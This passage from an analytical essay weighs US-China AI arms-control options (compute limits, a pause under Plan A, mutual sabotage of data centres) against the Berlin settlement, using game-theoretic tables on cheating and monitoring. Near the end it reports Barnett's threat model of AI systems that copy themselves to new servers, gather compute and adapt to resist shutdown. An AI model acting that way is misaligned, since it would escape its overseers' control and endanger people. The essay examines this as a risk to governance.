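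Research is a problem because better algorithms let developers do the same work with less compute. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years at the lower rate, or about 28 after two years at the higher rate. A fixed compute limit would then allow systems that it once prevented, and eventually people could train them on clusters too small to monitor.

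One possible check is to keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly, but this would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A government that stopped them from moving would be repeating, on a small scale, what the GDR did to its doctors and engineers. Barnett does not propose this, but negotiators might be tempted to impose such a restriction on people outside the talks.

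Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new, more efficient way of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run without people. He considers four reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections. Since nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, he advises governments to build the controls early. His case for urgency depends on how dangerous these models turn out to be, but keeping track of chips would cost relatively little even if he is wrong.

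Plan A, which the AI Futures Project announced in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), adds a timetable. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. According to Gan's summary, they pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, according to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

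During the pause, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. All AI research would be public, and dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. This partly addresses the suspicion that a pause would keep China in second place. Hatz describes how a similar suspicion helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Moscow saw that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Plan A, by contrast, would have the United States give up much of its lead and its secrecy, while China would have to open its own research and its most sensitive sites to inspection.

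Plan A also contains a version of the sabotage threat, called "mutually assured compute destruction". According to an interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the compute its rival had added since signing, either with kill switches or by attacking data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that destroying them would not start a world war. The Western garrison in Berlin was also within the rival's reach, but it kept the peace because attacking it probably would have started a war. Mongolians and Canadians might reasonably object to living beside the targets.

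The summary estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. It estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that checks might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. In its scenario, a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning, and it concludes that cheating would not be worth it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objects that China might cheat anyway, because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. The estimate does not address this objection, since it covers only the cheater's chance of winning.

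Opponents also question whether a pause is needed. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. A government that agreed with them would see Plan A as a large sacrifice with no benefit.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A pause may become less stable even if both sides obey it. Gan assumes that they stop improving their systems but keep building data centres. The follower stays the same distance behind, but if it cheated in the second year, it would have more compute than in the first and would catch up faster. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond.

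| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Can both sides still gain from the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | No |

The last column comes from a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats on the pause gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If the rival catches the cheating in time, both return to racing and get 1.0 each. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

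Monitoring has to have that 32 percent chance of making a discovery before the follower catches up. If discoveries come at random at a rate of *m* a month and the follower needs *w* months to catch up, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. A shorter *w* therefore requires a higher *m*, which costs more.

Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, from the pause, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. Gan sets the cost at 27 times *m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months. After 18.9 months, the follower could catch up faster than that, and monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth.

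This date depends on the terms. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the date would fall to month 10.9. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verified this, the date would rise to month 25.5.

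Rivals who are closer together have less time to start an agreement. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start at the original cost of monitoring. For the United States and China, this means that Chinese progress in chips would make a pause harder to keep, even while it made China more confident in negotiations.

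Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they are not a forecast for Plan A. His example starts the pause at a lower level of capability than Plan A does, and he assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In the example, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of capability first, so the follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead.

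The threat to resume racing may also be hard to believe. In the scenario behind Gan's other figures, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader who believed this would rather let a cheat continue than join the race, and the cheat would know it. The leader's threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and in this version the agreement would last from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The nuclear stage of Poodle Blanket, the American plan for responding to a blocked route to Berlin, had a similar weakness.

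Response time shrinks because compute grows, so a pause that also stopped data centre construction would remove the cause. Plan A's threat to destroy compute added after the deal would have a similar effect, if both sides believed it would work. Both points are inferences from Gan's model, which does not test either measure.

### Applying the Berlin conditions

The six conditions drawn from Berlin give different results for the four arrangements.

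| Condition | Two blocs | Capability limit | Sabotage threat | Compute limit and pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side secures its minimum on its own ground | Partly, while advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan | No, each needs the other to stop too | No, each must be able to reach the other's data centres | No, each needs the other to admit inspectors |
| Both can see the line | Partly, but smuggling is hidden | Hardly | They can see most attacks, but not what justifies one | Mostly, for large data centres |
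| Crossing takes a distinct act | No, chip performance is a scale | No, automation is gradual | Only the attack is distinct | Partly, since moving declared chips is distinct but the limit is a number |
| The cautious can restrain others | Partly, through licences | Only if governments control their companies | Uncertain in a crisis | Yes, if each government enforces the deal at home |
| Each can keep denouncing the arrangement | Yes | Partly | Yes | Hardly, once they have signed |
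| Both fear the alternative enough | Probably not | Only if both fear automated research | Yes, but fear could also cause an attack | Only if both fear superintelligence more than losing |

The two-bloc arrangement and the sabotage threat could develop without a signed agreement, as the Berlin settlement did. But with two blocs, both countries could still race, and under mutual sabotage, neither would know when the other might attack. A compute limit would do more to reduce the danger it is meant to address, but it would require both sides' consent and cooperation every month. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, which is more accurate than calling it a tacit settlement.

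A capability limit meets these conditions least well, although it is the most closely tied to the danger. It might still help as a shared warning sign. Both governments could agree that automated AI research would be a reason to begin stricter talks, even though they could not tell exactly when it began.

### Where the comparison with Berlin breaks down

Hatz lists several ways AI differs from nuclear weapons, including that it has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. She argues that a historical comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because we also learn from finding out why an old policy would fail. The comparison with Berlin has four important weaknesses.

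The first is that the sector border did not move, whereas a limit on compute or capability loses its meaning as algorithms improve and data centres grow. Governments could revise the limit on a schedule, but each revision would give both sides a chance to demand more or leave. Gan suggests planning for an earlier restart, or requiring faster detection as the pause goes on.

Software is also much harder to observe than a wall. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Patell and Guest explain that a country would have to prove both that its known systems were harmless and that it had no secret ones. Both are hard to verify, particularly if the country wants to keep details of its AI development private.

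The usual reply is to watch the hardware, which would work well for large training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends starting with compute because frontier AI cannot do without it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Chips that report their own location would require less access but more technical work. Watching hardware would work poorly for a stolen model running on a few chips, and it would not help much with weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, says that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Human control, which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on in Shenzhen, would be at least as hard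 to check.

A third difference is that companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments commanded the soldiers and police on both sides in Berlin. AI companies have their own reasons to keep developing it, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint as they grow richer. Patell and Guest reply that governments buy AI from these companies and may become more closely involved with them. Foreign governments may also assume a close connection where none exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

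Governments have considerable power over companies, since they can license chips, inspect data centres and prosecute executives. The harder problem is political, because a government whose economy depended on a few AI companies might find them as difficult to refuse as Khrushchev found Ulbricht.

The fourth and most serious difference is that an AI system might escape its owner's control without any government having decided to cross a line. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and attempting to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

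Threats of retaliation would not deter such a system the way Kennedy's threats deterred Khrushchev. The other country might also mistake an escape for an attack, so a working incident channel would be worth having even without any limit on AI. A pause would reduce the danger but not remove it. In Gan's model, existing systems still pose a risk during a pause, though that risk falls as safety research accumulates.

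Supporters of a limited agreement can reply that it doesn't have to solve all these problems. The Berlin settlement left much unsolved but still made war less likely. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could prevent an attack, and in Gan's example a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. On this view, the two governments could begin with what they can see best, declaring their largest data centres and agreeing not to move the chips secretly.

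The reply is persuasive about deterrence but less so about safety. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheated would still go undetected about two times in three. When someone challenged the boundary in Berlin, the other side usually knew within hours and could send the tanks home. If a secret project produced a dangerous AI system, the rival country might learn of it only after other people had copies.
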